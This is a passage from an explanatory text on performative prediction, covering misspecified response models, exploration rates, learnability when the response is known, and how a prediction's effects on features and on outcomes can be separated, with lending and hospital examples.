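The chosen model's true risk is at most B + S above its calculated risk. Its calculated risk is no higher than the performative optimum's calculated risk, which is at most B + S above the optimum's true risk. For a broad class of problems, S shrinks as 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, but B, the misspecification error, stays the same however much data the predictor collects.

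They illustrate this with a coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast θ. Suppose the true chance is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.1θ², but the forecaster assumes a straight line, 0.5 + βθ. With forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting β is 0.175. The forecaster chooses θ = 0.6346, while the true optimum is 0.6340. The excess risk is less than one millionth, compared with the 0.05 the bound allows, so a wrong model can do far better than the bound guarantees.

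The same model is much worse at measuring effects. It implies that raising the forecast by 0.2 always adds 3.5 percentage points to the chance of heads. The true increase is 2.4 points when the forecast goes from 0 to 0.2 and 5.6 points when it goes from 0.8 to 1. A forecaster using it could therefore choose almost perfectly and still misjudge its own influence by a third or more.

A predictor can instead explore without assuming a form for the response, as the bandit method of Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner does. Lin and Zrnic give that method's excess risk as about n^(−1/(d+1)) for a model with d parameters. With ten parameters and 10,000 data points, this is 0.43, while the 1/√n rate for an assumed form gives 0.01. Ignoring constants, the assumed form does better unless its misspecification error is above about 0.4, which would be very large for a loss between 0 and 1. The bandit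 method would need about 100 billion data points to reduce its excess risk to 0.1. With one parameter the two rates are equal, so assuming a form adds misspecification error without speeding up learning. With enough data, exploration does better than a misspecified form in any dimension.

Non-strategic applicants are less of a problem here than they were for retraining. Lin and Zrnic show that if a share p of people behave arbitrarily and the model is right about the rest, the misspecification error is at most proportional to p. In the lending example, if 10% of applicants were not strategic, the best cut-off would be 647, while a bank that assumed everyone was strategic would choose 650.

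The main difficulty is that B is unknown. A predictor that has deployed varied models can at least check whether the fitted form matches the data in every part of the range, which a bank with one fixed formula cannot do. Lin and Zrnic warn that a coarse model may fit well on average while misrepresenting some demographic groups, and they expect their approach to help little when the predictor knows very little about how people respond.

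### A known response and unknown people

A predictor may have no data from after its own deployment but know from another source, such as an earlier trial, how outcomes respond to predictions. In *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) ask whether a predictor in this position can still learn a good classifier from old records alone. They mainly consider responses in which a prediction changes the probability of an outcome from q to aq + b, where the numbers a and b depend on which of two possible predictions is made.

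One of their examples is a medical forecast that does harm by causing stress. Suppose a forecast that a disease will progress raises the probability of progression from q to 0.8q + 0.2, while a hopeful forecast changes nothing. The hospital can then estimate from its old records how often any classifier would be wrong after deployment. For patients with q = 45%, a hopeful forecast would be wrong 45% of the time. A gloomy one would raise the rate of progression to 56%, so it would be wrong 44% of the time. A hospital that cared only about accuracy would choose the gloomy forecast, and 11 more of every hundred such patients would get worse.

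Kirev and colleagues prove that, if the four numbers describing the response are known, any class of models that is learnable in the ordinary sense remains learnable here, even if the learner knows nothing in advance about the distribution of patients. If the learner knows the four numbers only to within ranges whose lengths add up to ε, its excess error may be as high as 2ε, plus a sampling error that shrinks with more records. They also prove that, for any algorithm and any number of records, there is a case in which the excess error is at least ε/4 with probability one-half or more. Data from before deployment contain no information about the response, so the predictor has to get the four numbers from an experiment or another source.

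The paper extends the result to responses in which features change too. The learner weights each old record by how much more or less common such records will be after deployment. This requires that deployment produces no kind of record that was impossible before, and that no weight exceeds a fixed limit. Perfectly rational applicants violate the first condition. If scores vary continuously, a score of exactly 620 had zero probability before deployment, but many applicants have it afterwards.

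### When features and outcomes both respond

Knowing M(x, ŷ) is enough to forecast a new model's effects only if people's features stay the same. If features change in response to the model, its applicants will have different features, and the relationship between features and outcomes may also change.

Suppose applicants who have always scored 620 default 20% of the time at the high interest rate and 15% at the low one. For applicants at 600, the figures are 25% and 20%. The bank announces a cut-off of 620 for the low rate, and someone at 600 raises their score to 620. If they did it by paying off debts that made them more likely to default, their risk may fall to 15%, as M predicts. If they only tidied up their credit file, it is 20%. M gives the same prediction in both cases, because it uses only the new score. The bank would need to know the expected outcome as a function of the original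 features, the new features and the prediction. Outcome performativity is the special case in which the original and new features are always the same.

Which features people change depends on the rule and on how the cost of a change grows with its size. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), costs rise in proportion to the change, so people put all their effort into the one feature that raises their score most cheaply. If opening a new credit line earns more points per dollar than paying off debt, everyone who responds opens credit lines, and defaults may not fall at all. Under the quadratic costs that Harris and colleagues assume, people usually do some of each. Two models can therefore predict the same rise in scores but different changes in how likely people are to repay. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a bank sees the new features as soon as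 people apply, but it may have to wait years to learn whether their risk of default has changed.

Medicine has the same problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a hospital that offers follow-up care to patients with a high predicted risk of readmission. The care may prevent readmissions, which is an effect on the outcome. Patients who want the care may also exaggerate their symptoms, which changes the features. If readmissions then fall among patients labelled high risk, the care may have worked, or the group may now include healthier people.

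Randomising individual scores does not separate these effects, because everyone whose score is randomised has prepared for the same rule. Varying the published rule shows how people prepare. But in that case the instrumental method fails for a bank, because the rule affects defaults through interest rates as well as through applicants' features.

A bank could combine the two experiments. Suppose that in some randomly chosen cities it announces a rule that rewards paying off debt, and in the others it keeps the old rule. Under the new rule, applicants pay off $1,000 more on average, and defaults fall by four percentage points. A lottery over interest rates within each city shows that the lower rates they qualified for account for three of those points. If the effects of lower debt and lower rates add up, and the same people apply under both rules, paying off $1,000 of debt lowers defaults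 by one point. An analyst who used the announced rule as an instrument and ignored interest rates would have estimated a four-point reduction.
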